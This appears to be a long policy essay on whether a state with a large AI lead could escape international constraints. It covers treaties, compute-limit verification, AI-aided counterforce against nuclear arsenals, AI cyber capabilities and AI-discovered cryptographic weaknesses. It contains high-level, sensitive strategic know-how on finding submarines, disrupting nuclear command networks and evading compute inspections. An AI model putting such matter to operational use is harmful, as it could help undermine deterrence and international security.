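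Support has been shrinking. About 60 states backed the Seoul blueprint, but only 35 of the 85 at A Coruña signed the declaration there. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* suggests that the American and Chinese refusals made other countries hesitate. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would prefer that everyone hold back, but fears being the only one that does.

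The Lima statement is the only one of these in which the leaders of both leading states addressed a specific act. They gave up little by making it, because no president wants to hand the launch decision to a machine. They promised nothing about AI that might detect an attack, choose the targets or advise the president to fire. Joe Biden has since left office, and a joint statement does not bind his successor.

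### A treaty without the great powers

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can negotiate one among themselves outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did. In 1996 CCW members agreed only to restrict these mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited every willing government to sign a full ban within about a year. Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed voting, so no state had a veto. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and left when it did not get them. That December, 122 states signed the treaty. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

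The treaty nevertheless coincided with large changes among states outside it. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. Legal exports have practically stopped. The United States has not used the mines on any significant scale since the 1991 Gulf War, and it cut its stockpile from over 10 million to about 3 million. Landmine Monitor, a research project run by campaigners for the ban, once estimated that China had 110 million. China later reported fewer than 5 million.

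These changes are weaker evidence of the treaty's influence than they appear. The United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. The Chinese starting figure was an outside estimate, and the 1996 CCW rules separately required China to get rid of mines that metal detectors could not find. Still, the political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the ban influenced American conduct even though the United States refused to join. The record is consistent with this, since American administrations kept feeling obliged to explain why their policy was close to the treaty's.

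War has since weakened the ban. Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was a member of the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and their governments said they could no longer give up a defensive weapon that Russia was using freely. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

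A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could probably be ready within a couple of years. It might discourage exports and make some allied armies refuse to operate certain American systems. But mines were an old weapon of modest value to the United States, because its air power and precision missiles could do much of the same work. G in the simple test was therefore small, and even mild disapproval could matter. Drones that find their own targets when the enemy jams their radio links are much more valuable to any army that has watched the war in Ukraine. If members came to fear a non-member with such drones, they would have the same reason to leave as Finland did.

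### The dead zone

A treaty that included the great powers would need verification, and some scholars think AI is close to the worst possible subject for it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, set out the general argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). In their theory, two properties of a technology matter: how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian versions, and how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy.

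If the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely to detect cheating. If the technology is also widespread, close examination exposes much that is unrelated to the agreement. States can usually manage one of these problems. Satellites can monitor missile silos, for example, because silos are easy to recognize. Uranium enrichment can serve a reactor or a bomb, but it happens in a few specialized plants, which a government can open to nuclear inspectors without giving them access to its whole military. When both problems occur together, any inspection thorough enough to catch a violation reveals too much for states to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a dead zone for arms control.

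AI appears to belong there, because armies and businesses use the same chips and models. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell military use from civilian use could learn how the other side plans its wars, or copy the model.

Vaynman and Volpe's alternative is a cartel of the states and firms that already dominate the technology. Its members would control supply by agreeing on what to sell, publish and withhold, and would cut off business with any member that broke the agreement. They could monitor trade among themselves without inspecting each other's weapons. The nuclear regime offers a model. Vaynman and Andrew Coe argued in 2015 that Washington and Moscow, though enemies, had colluded to keep nuclear weapons from others because both gained from it. Firms would have to belong to an AI cartel because they own the models and much of the expertise.

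Such a cartel might keep dangerous models away from terrorists and small states. It would be difficult to hold together, since Chinese companies win users abroad by publishing models for anyone to download, and Beijing would have to stop them. More importantly, it would not restrain the leading states, which would keep their capabilities while everyone else found it harder to catch up. An agreement between the United States and China could restrain either of them only if it also limited what they built themselves.

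### Could inspectors check computing power?

The best reply to the dead-zone argument is that a rule could limit the size of training runs, whatever their purpose. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips, running for weeks and drawing as much electricity as a town. Inspectors enforcing such a limit would not have to tell a military model from a civilian one.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might check large AI training runs. Governments would first track chips from the factory, so that inspectors knew how many each side had. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of every large run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and check that their fingerprints matched a recorded run. They could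 also repeat a short piece of the training to check that the record was accurate.

Random sampling makes this less work than it sounds. Suppose a forbidden run uses 1 percent of the chips on the list, and checking any one of those chips would expose it. The chance of missing the run after k checks is about 0.99 to the power k, so 300 checks would catch it about 95 percent of the time, whether the country had 100,000 chips or several million. If the run used only 0.1 percent of the chips, 300 checks would catch it about 26 percent of the time, and inspectors would need roughly 3,000 to reach 95 percent.

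States could also reduce the risk of exposing secrets. A computer that both sides had examined could do the comparison in a sealed room and report only whether the run complied, so no foreign inspector would see the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, all of which a cheat would have to defeat. Some use security features inside the chips, others use separate devices attached to them, and others rely on people, including whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of the equipment.

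The arithmetic also leaves out chips that are missing from the list. China increasingly makes its own chips, which records from foreign factories would not cover, and China would be suspicious of classified US sites. Any limit on computing power loosens over time, because better methods produce an equally capable model with fewer chips. A limit on training would not prevent a state from gaining power by running many copies of a model it has already trained.

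These difficulties are serious, but they don't rule out every agreement on AI. Vaynman and Volpe's argument is convincing for rules on how states use AI and much weaker for rules on the largest training runs. That is a problem for the Geneva process, which deals with use. Whether a drone waits for a human to approve each attack may depend on a few lines of software that an operator can change after the inspectors leave. A limit on computing power would be easier to check and would directly restrict the size of a state's lead. No government has put such a limit into a treaty, and the schemes for pacing AI that companies and officials discussed in 2026 remain proposals.

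### What the law leaves open

Some existing law applies to a state with a large AI lead. The United Nations Charter forbids it from attacking other countries except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. The laws of war require it to spare civilians, whatever weapons it uses, and the bans on chemical and biological weapons apply even if an AI system designed them. But the United States or China could veto any attempt by the Council to enforce these rules against itself.

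All of these rules concern particular acts or weapons. No international rule stops a state from building as many data centers as it can afford, automating its AI research or keeping the results secret. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified, does not cover national defense. A state could have fully obeyed the treaty that most states wanted in Geneva, with a human officer approving every strike, and still used superior AI to find an enemy's missile submarines, break into its command network and demand its surrender.

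## Would nuclear weapons still deter a state with far better AI?

A nuclear-armed government could refuse to surrender as long as it could still destroy some of the leading state's cities after being attacked. This second-strike capability depends less on how many warheads it owns than on how many would survive the attack and reach their targets.

An attacker can defeat a retaliatory nuclear strike by destroying the victim's weapons before launch, cutting the links that carry the order to fire, or shooting down whatever the victim launches. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, considered all three methods in an interview with 80,000 Hours and concluded that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon is more confident of this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race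 and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation disagrees, arguing in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a large AI lead could make a counterforce strike (an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them) practical by the mid-2030s.

The three methods also reinforce one another. A missile shield that could never stop 600 warheads might stop the six left after a first strike. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a state with an effective shield could strike first without having to destroy its opponent's entire arsenal.

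### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find, and one may carry as many as 200 warheads. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for them, but nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Only low-frequency sound travels far under water, and the sea distorts it and adds noise.

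AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals that mean little separately, such as sounds, small disturbances in the magnetic field and wakes on the surface. During the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines by putting underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the submarines had to pass, and sending aircraft and attack submarines after the ones it heard. Pimpale quotes a mid-1980s commander of the Pacific Fleet as saying the navy could count the Soviet missile submarines and "know exactly where they were." The navy has probably lost that ability. In 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer doubted that it could reliably find even China's fairly noisy submarines in a crisis.

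Pimpale thinks a leading state could regain it with large fleets of satellites. Some would use radar to look for wakes, and others would use lasers, which in clear weather might reveal a submarine down to about 200 meters. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. He estimates that designing and building this system might take two to four years if AI removed the delays.

The defender could act before the leader finished, by jamming the sensors or setting out decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Russia and China already keep their missile submarines near home, where their navies can chase off anyone who follows. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that they could even use Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, which no hunting submarine can enter. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

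Pimpale does not think that either the United States or China would clearly have an easier time finding the other's submarines. An American search could begin in known waters near the Chinese coast, but Chinese ships would interfere with it. American submarines patrol the deep ocean, so China would have to search most of the world.

### Missiles on land

Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on large trucks. In peacetime most of these launchers sit in garrisons that satellites can see. In a crisis their crews drive them out, often at night or under cloud, and hide them in tunnels or under bridges.

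AI is well suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China's parades in Beijing provide pictures of its launchers for training a model. Even an approximate position would help. Most public studies assume that the attacker would bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so a smaller area would take fewer warheads. Radar satellites can image launchers through cloud and at night, but not inside tunnels, and steep valleys block their view.

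The defender's best countermeasures are cheap and don't require good AI. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and dummy launchers, and Winter-Levy adds that the trucks carrying the missiles could drive faster. However, moving nuclear missiles at higher speeds has its own dangers.

Missile silos cannot be hidden, so their main protection, apart from concrete, is that their owner might fire the missiles before the attacker's warheads land, a policy known as launch on warning. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could hit an inland silo in about ten, which might leave too little time to confirm the attack and order a reply. Pimpale considers destroying silos the easiest part of a disarming strike and the part that depends least on AI.

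Even with far better AI, a state would need many weapons to destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that the United States would need 2,890 warheads to hit Russia's fixed nuclear targets, nearly twice the number of long-range warheads that New START later allowed each side to deploy. More accurate missiles would reduce the number needed.

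### Command networks

The American system for controlling nuclear weapons consists of more than 150 parts, including radars, airborne command posts and satellites that detect the heat of a launch. AI might help an attacker track the mobile parts, but it would be little use against a bunker 700 meters underground, because the difficulty is in destroying it.

Better AI would probably matter soonest in cyberattacks, because they depend almost entirely on software and intelligence. Military networks run a lot of old code that almost certainly contains flaws. An intruder might blind the warning systems or delay an order to launch. Winter-Levy thinks the attacker would mainly gain extra time to destroy the weapons. Similarly, Fearon argues that the victim could eventually restore its communications, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons by other means.

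An intruder would also have to stay inside the network undetected for a long time. If the victim found the intrusion, it could fix the flaw and might conclude that an attack had begun. A government worried about intrusion could isolate its systems more strictly from outside networks and keep backups that use different software and radio frequencies.

Cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same situation. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically, but according to Pimpale, it only passed the authority to launch to officers in a bunker, who would then decide. An attacker would have to plan for both possibilities.

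### Missile defense

The United States has 44 interceptors for defending its territory against long-range missiles, and each has about a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. If one enemy submarine survived a first strike and fired 100 warheads, the United States would have to fire nine interceptors at each warhead, or 900 in all, for a 90 percent chance of stopping every one. Even this estimate assumes that misses are independent and that no decoy fools the radar.

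At the current price of about $70 million each, those interceptors would cost $63 billion. Pimpale expects AI to cut the price to about $3 million each, which would reduce the total to $2.7 billion. Silos cost another $21 million each, so he suggests grouping several interceptors together.

He also proposes putting 100,000 small interceptors in orbit for roughly $20 billion, or $200,000 each including launch. Winter-Levy gives a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The two figures are for different systems, but the second is 175 times the first, and much of the disagreement about AI and deterrence is over which is closer to the truth.

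Lower prices do not remove the physical problems. An orbiting interceptor spends most of its time too far from any given launch point to hit a missile fired there, so a submarine that fired ten missiles in quick succession could use up all the interceptors within reach. Pimpale acknowledges this and proposes adding more interceptors. AI might get better at telling warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from the enemy's missile tests, and the enemy could stage those tests to mislead it.

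A state can also deliver a warhead without a missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack air bases. Fearon asks why a state facing a perfect shield would not smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way, given how many drugs cross well-guarded borders.

### How good would a first strike have to be?

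Suppose an attacker has the same chance of destroying each of China's roughly 600 warheads, and that destroying one doesn't change its chance of destroying another.

| Targets | Chance of destroying each | Expected surviving warheads | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 single warheads | 0.99 | 6 | 0.24% |
| 600 single warheads | 0.999 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 600 single warheads | 0.9998 | 0.1 | About 90% |
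| 1,000 single warheads | 0.99 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 60 groups of 10 warheads | 0.99 | 6 | 55% |

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 600 warheads should expect six to survive, and has only a 0.24 percent chance of destroying them all (0.99 to the power 600). For a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, it would have to destroy each warhead with a probability of about 0.9998, or roughly one failure in 5,700. China could have 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to a Pentagon forecast that Pimpale cites. The fourth row shows how much harder that would make the task.

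Many real warheads share a submarine or a truck, so they survive or are destroyed together. In the last row, this leaves the attacker only 60 targets to find. Its chance of complete success rises to 55 percent, but if it fails, at least ten warheads survive. A flaw in the attacker's tracking software could likewise save every launcher of one type.

Shared failures can also help the attacker. If a cyberattack had a 30 percent chance of preventing the whole force from launching until the attacker had destroyed it, the attacker would have at least a 30 percent chance of escaping retaliation, even if its odds against each warhead were poor. The figures in the table could therefore be far too low or far too high, and a government planning a strike would have trouble finding out which.

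*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large the prize must be before a first strike is worthwhile. If π is the chance of complete success, D the damage from retaliation and I a fixed cost, the prize must exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If D is 1,000 and I is zero, the prize must be worth about 10 at a 99 percent chance of success, about 111 at 90 percent, and more than 400,000 at 0.24 percent.

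The formula treats all retaliation as equally bad, but whether it is remains one of the oldest disputes in nuclear strategy. Most academic theorists think a strike that destroyed 90 percent of an enemy's weapons would be pointless, because the rest would still cause a catastrophe. Such a strike on China would leave it with 60 warheads. American policy has long favored damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who held that view might attack with a much lower chance of destroying every weapon.

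### An attack nobody can rehearse

Fearon doubts that AI could ever make a leader confident enough to attempt a disarming strike. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform correctly within minutes, and nobody can practice the strike on the real target. An air traffic system is also very complicated, but its operators run it every day and learn from its faults. Simulations of a first strike would depend on guesses about what the enemy had hidden, and better AI would not show which guesses were wrong.

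Deception makes it even harder to find every weapon. Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining so much uncertain data to find them all may be more than any computer could do. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. A commander can also choose hiding places at random, for example by tossing a coin in private, so that even a superhuman analyst could not predict the choice.

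Fearon also objects to assuming that AI could do anything physics does not forbid. An AI that could brainwash a country's missile officers would defeat deterrence, but it could presumably brainwash the country's leaders too, which would make nuclear weapons a minor concern.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani put the same problem in political terms. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads based on that claim, with no way to check it first.

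The point about rehearsal is strong for the operation as a whole but weaker for its parts. The American navy followed real Soviet submarines for years, so it knew how well it could track them. A state could test interceptors against its own missiles, and it would have some reason to trust an AI system that had correctly located launchers every day for two years. But nobody could test whether all the parts would work at once against an enemy trying to stop them.

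### What if the weapons became cheap?

Pimpale's shorter article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), argues that deterrence has lasted because defeating it is too expensive, and that AI could change this. In his scenario, AI does most office work and programming by the mid-2030s but need not be superintelligent, and either the United States or China is well ahead.

The leading state attacks in peacetime, without warning. Bombers are at their bases and launchers are in their garrisons, so only a few submarines are hard to find. Three things must then be true together:

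- The victim cannot launch its silo missiles in time.
- The attacker finds or disables nearly all the submarines and any launchers on the road.
- Missile defense can handle whatever is left.

Pimpale relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile's price stays the same, the defender has the advantage. The rival could respond with more missiles or better decoys, but the leader's AI would design an answer faster than the rival could field its next countermeasure. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead could go from that point to being able to disarm its rival in two to five years.

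Leopold Aschenbrenner made a bolder version of this argument in 2024. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) summarizes his claim that superintelligent systems would locate an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are undecided about whether he is right. They note that nuclear weapons are simple, old machines that nobody can hack directly, and that physics limits how far a submarine's noise carries. But they think people underestimate AI more often than they overestimate it.

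Pimpale's cost figures are less favorable to his argument than he suggests. At the two rocket companies he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and administration make up between 49 and 69 percent of spending, and this is the work AI could most easily take over. If AI did all of it for nothing, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper parts and manufacturing. Pimpale gives reasons to expect this. For example, a satellite sensor that sells for more than $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Still, he names mass production as one of his main uncertainties, because much of the skill workers bring to it has never been written down.

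### Where the two sides divide

Pimpale thinks finding and intercepting weapons mostly takes money, since the methods are known and only need to be used on a larger scale. Fearon thinks it mostly takes information. An attacker cannot prove that the enemy has no other submarine, or that a truck under a net is a decoy, no matter how many satellites it has. Each is probably right about different weapons. Cheap production would help a lot against missiles that the attacker can see, but much less against a device hidden in a warehouse near a port.

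They also disagree about speed. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI produces a military advantage faster than other nuclear states can adapt. He and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could leave an arsenal vulnerable for short periods. Military bureaucracies usually take years to adopt new technology, but that slows the defender as well as the attacker.

The leader would have trouble building a shield against surviving weapons both quickly and secretly. Rivals would see 100,000 interceptors going into orbit and would start hiding more weapons. Pimpale suggests that the leader could disguise some of the satellites, for example as data centers, but the secret would have to last for years. Rivals would be less likely to notice a sudden improvement in the leader's ability to find their weapons. If an AI system got much better at interpreting images that the United States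 already collects, nothing visible would change, and China might keep relying on launchers that were no longer hidden.

An attacker would also have to consider other nuclear powers. If China disarmed the United States, it would still face Britain and France, which have promised to treat an attack on one NATO member as an attack on all. If the United States disarmed China, Russia would have good reason to fear being next. On balance, the skeptics have the better case that a disarming strike on a large, alert nuclear power would not be reliable. Their case is weaker for a country that has few submarines and adapts slowly, and it assumes that the attacker would want near certainty of success before striking.

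### What would a surviving deterrent protect?

A nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack protects its owner's existence and core territory. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its wealth, yet they cannot safely invade it. Fearon writes that the stronger side can win a conventional war even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one that wants something less important. AI could make the leading state much richer without making it care more about the outcome.

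For the same reason, an arsenal protects only the interests its owner would risk a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They expect that if China won the AI race, the United States could still defend its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They think the leading state might start more proxy wars, because it would expect to win them.

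Nuclear deterrence would not protect states without nuclear weapons unless a nuclear ally took the risk for them. Markets and influence are even harder to defend with nuclear threats. No government could plausibly threaten to destroy a city because foreign AI companies had bankrupted its own companies, or because its neighbors had begun to follow the leading state's advice. The leading state could still take over much of the world's trade and decide most of its smaller conflicts, even if it never interfered with its rivals' arsenals.

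### Would more states want the bomb?

Nuclear powers would react to the fear of a disarming strike long before anyone could carry one out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the mere impression that a rival can find a state's weapons might undermine deterrence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general John Shanahan expects AI that reliably finds submarines to erode a state's confidence that it could retaliate.

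Building more warheads is the safest response, though an expensive one. A worried government might instead launch on warning, let junior officers fire, or set its weapons to launch automatically unless someone regularly sent a signal to stop them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch might appeal especially to weaker states that are losing ground. Automated launch could also strengthen their position, and Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the surer a state is that its weapons would survive, the less likely it is to take such risks. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of launches, but the Arms Control Association notes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance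 of Terror* that they have not agreed on what this means or how to enforce it.

A state's decisive AI advantage could make countries without nuclear weapons more or less likely to seek them, and there is little direct evidence either way. North Korea's survival is an obvious argument for having them. If AI made conventional armies useless against the leading state, more governments might decide they needed nuclear weapons too. But a new arsenal would be small, and small arsenals are the easiest to destroy. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each warhead would almost never destroy all 600 of China's, but it would destroy an entire arsenal of ten about nine times out of ten.

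If states lost faith in nuclear deterrence, a first bomb would be less useful against the leading state, though it might still work well against a neighbor with ordinary AI. The most likely new nuclear powers are probably rich countries that have relied on American protection and come to doubt it. South Korea, for example, could want a bomb to deter North Korea even if it could not hide one from the United States or China.

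## Can weaker states blunt the advantage or catch up?

Weaker states can shrink an AI lead without threatening anyone. They can find defenses that make the leader's new capabilities less useful, which lowers G in the simple test, or they can acquire the same capabilities themselves. Both take time, so the outcome depends on whether the lead lasts longer than it takes to build a defense or a copy.

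### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

Counter-innovation means answering an enemy's new weapon with a new defense, and in Ukraine it has often taken only weeks. The United States supplied Ukraine with Excalibur, an artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. The defense analyst Daniel Patt told Congress in 2024 that its success rate fell from about 70 percent when Ukraine first used it to 6 percent six weeks later, because Russia had learned to jam it.

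Small attack drones went through several rounds of countermeasures. Pilots steered them by radio, so each side deployed jammers, and pilots switched frequencies. In 2024 Russia began flying drones that trailed kilometers of fiber-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Ukraine copied them, and both armies hung nets over their supply roads. Nets work just as well against drones designed with better computers. Weisiger adds that a military AI would probably have blind spots when first deployed, and that a motivated enemy could find them.

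But Russia and Ukraine are fairly evenly matched, both have foreign suppliers, and they have had years to learn from each other. Weisiger accepts that AI would widen the gap between modern and outdated militaries, and he cites the Iraq War as a warning to countries with outdated ones. American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003. Russia needed twice as long to counter one kind of shell, so an outdated military may lose before it has time to adapt.

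How often the leader introduces new weapons matters too. If each one works for six weeks before the enemy finds a countermeasure, a leader that introduces one every six months leaves the enemy exposed for less than a quarter of the time. If AI shortens that interval to six weeks, the enemy is always exposed, although the leader would also have to manufacture all those weapons.

### Project Glasswing and the race to patch

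New cyber weapons can be made without a factory, so defenders have less warning. An attacker has to find a software flaw and write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. The defender has to find and fix the flaw, preferably first.

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access to the model to secure their software, along with up to $100 million in usage credits. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

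Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. These figures measure each model's lead over the trend, not the American lead over China, which also averages seven months.

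The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Epoch AI points out that Glasswing also greatly increased spending on finding flaws, so older models might have found many of the same ones. The volunteers who maintain curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI scanners on it, and Mythos Preview found one more flaw, a minor one.

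A defender that is slightly behind can partly make up for its weaker model by running it more, because the search for software flaws is easy to divide among many copies. If China's models are seven months behind American ones, they can probably still find most of the flaws in Chinese software that an American model would find, but at a higher cost.

Models' sharp improvement at writing exploits is more worrying, especially for anyone who installs updates slowly. Attackers can locate a flaw by studying the published fix, and a model that writes exploits well shortens the time they need to use it. Epoch AI expects that organizations would have to patch much faster if such models became widely available. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that hospitals, water plants and other organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic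 issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

Professional network defenders had been calmer in the spring. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought the alarm went beyond what anyone knew about its real-world use.

Giving defenders early access to new models seems to work, but the leading state and its companies decide who gets it. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that governments around the world wanted to try the new models, and that by mid-May outside tests had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber just as good as Mythos. That meant there was a second supplier, but it was also American. Foreigners can also lose their access, as some did in June 2026. Fixes to widely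 used software protect everyone who installs them, including the leader's rivals. They don't protect software that only the Chinese or Russian military uses, and a leader planning an attack would keep the most useful flaws secret.

A weaker state can isolate a system from outside networks without having a good AI model. Isolation makes the system slower to update and more awkward to use, and it can fail, as it did against Stuxnet. Even without complete isolation, a determined attacker may achieve less than people expect. Weisiger notes that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but never managed to disable Ukrainian society.

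### The weaknesses in cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Most older systems use RSA or elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency NIST has published "post-quantum" replacements based on different problems.

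On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's new standards. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Johnson (2026) notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the discovery breaks those algorithms or only makes them somewhat weaker than people thought.

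The companies went first to the US government, saying they had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Talks with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI began in the summer, according to an Axios report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*. The government asked the companies to pause the work, and it is unclear whether they all did.

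The United States told Britain's cybersecurity agency about the discovery through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The public heard on December 2, when the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai, 2026).

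Outsiders do not know how long Washington kept the secret, because the companies are also withholding the dates of their discoveries. During that time, the American government knew of a weakness in systems that most other governments probably use, and almost none of those governments knew about it. This may be the clearest case so far of an AI lead giving one state a secret advantage over the rest. Washington gave up part of that advantage by issuing a warning, because American banks and agencies rely on the same mathematics and it could hardly protect them without alerting everyone else.

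Most organizations will need years to move to the new standards:

| Who | What has to move | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Cloudflare | Its own systems | 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| British organizations | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US agencies | Most important systems | 2030 for keys, 2031 for digital signatures |
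| US agencies | Everything else | 2035 |

The American dates come from *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) instead gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition, and reports that new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. Cloudflare brought its date forward after the warning, according to *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026).

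If a hostile state had made this discovery and kept quiet, even a short lead would have let it read a great deal. Ordinary web traffic is better protected than the table suggests. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and Martin reports that devices with automatic updates will get it without their owners doing anything. Old equipment that can't be updated will take longer to protect. Even switching to post-quantum encryption quickly would not protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded.

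The new standards are public, so China and Russia can adopt them too, and China began choosing its own in 2025. AI might also weaken the replacements. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos Preview helped weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. In late November, Anthropic published research that made it somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards, though not enough for anyone to stop using them. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was already changing its algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard mathematical problems at once.

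Even then, some secrets would be safe. A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which the sender and receiver exchange in advance and use only once. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that nobody can break it, whatever their intelligence or computing power. Because both sides need the key beforehand, the method suits orders to a submarine much better than online shopping.

### How far behind are the followers?

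Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. A country with no frontier laboratory can therefore be only months behind if it has enough chips.

These lags may understate the American lead, because they compare only released models. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with models that outsiders could not test. Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, and the size of the gap between the two countries' unreleased models is unknown. Two states with the same model can also differ in power, because a state with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies.

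### Distillation, theft and independent discovery

The cheapest way to catch up is distillation. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The new model learns from finished solutions, so its developer avoids much of the trial and error that the original developer paid for. The developer using distillation does not get the stronger model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

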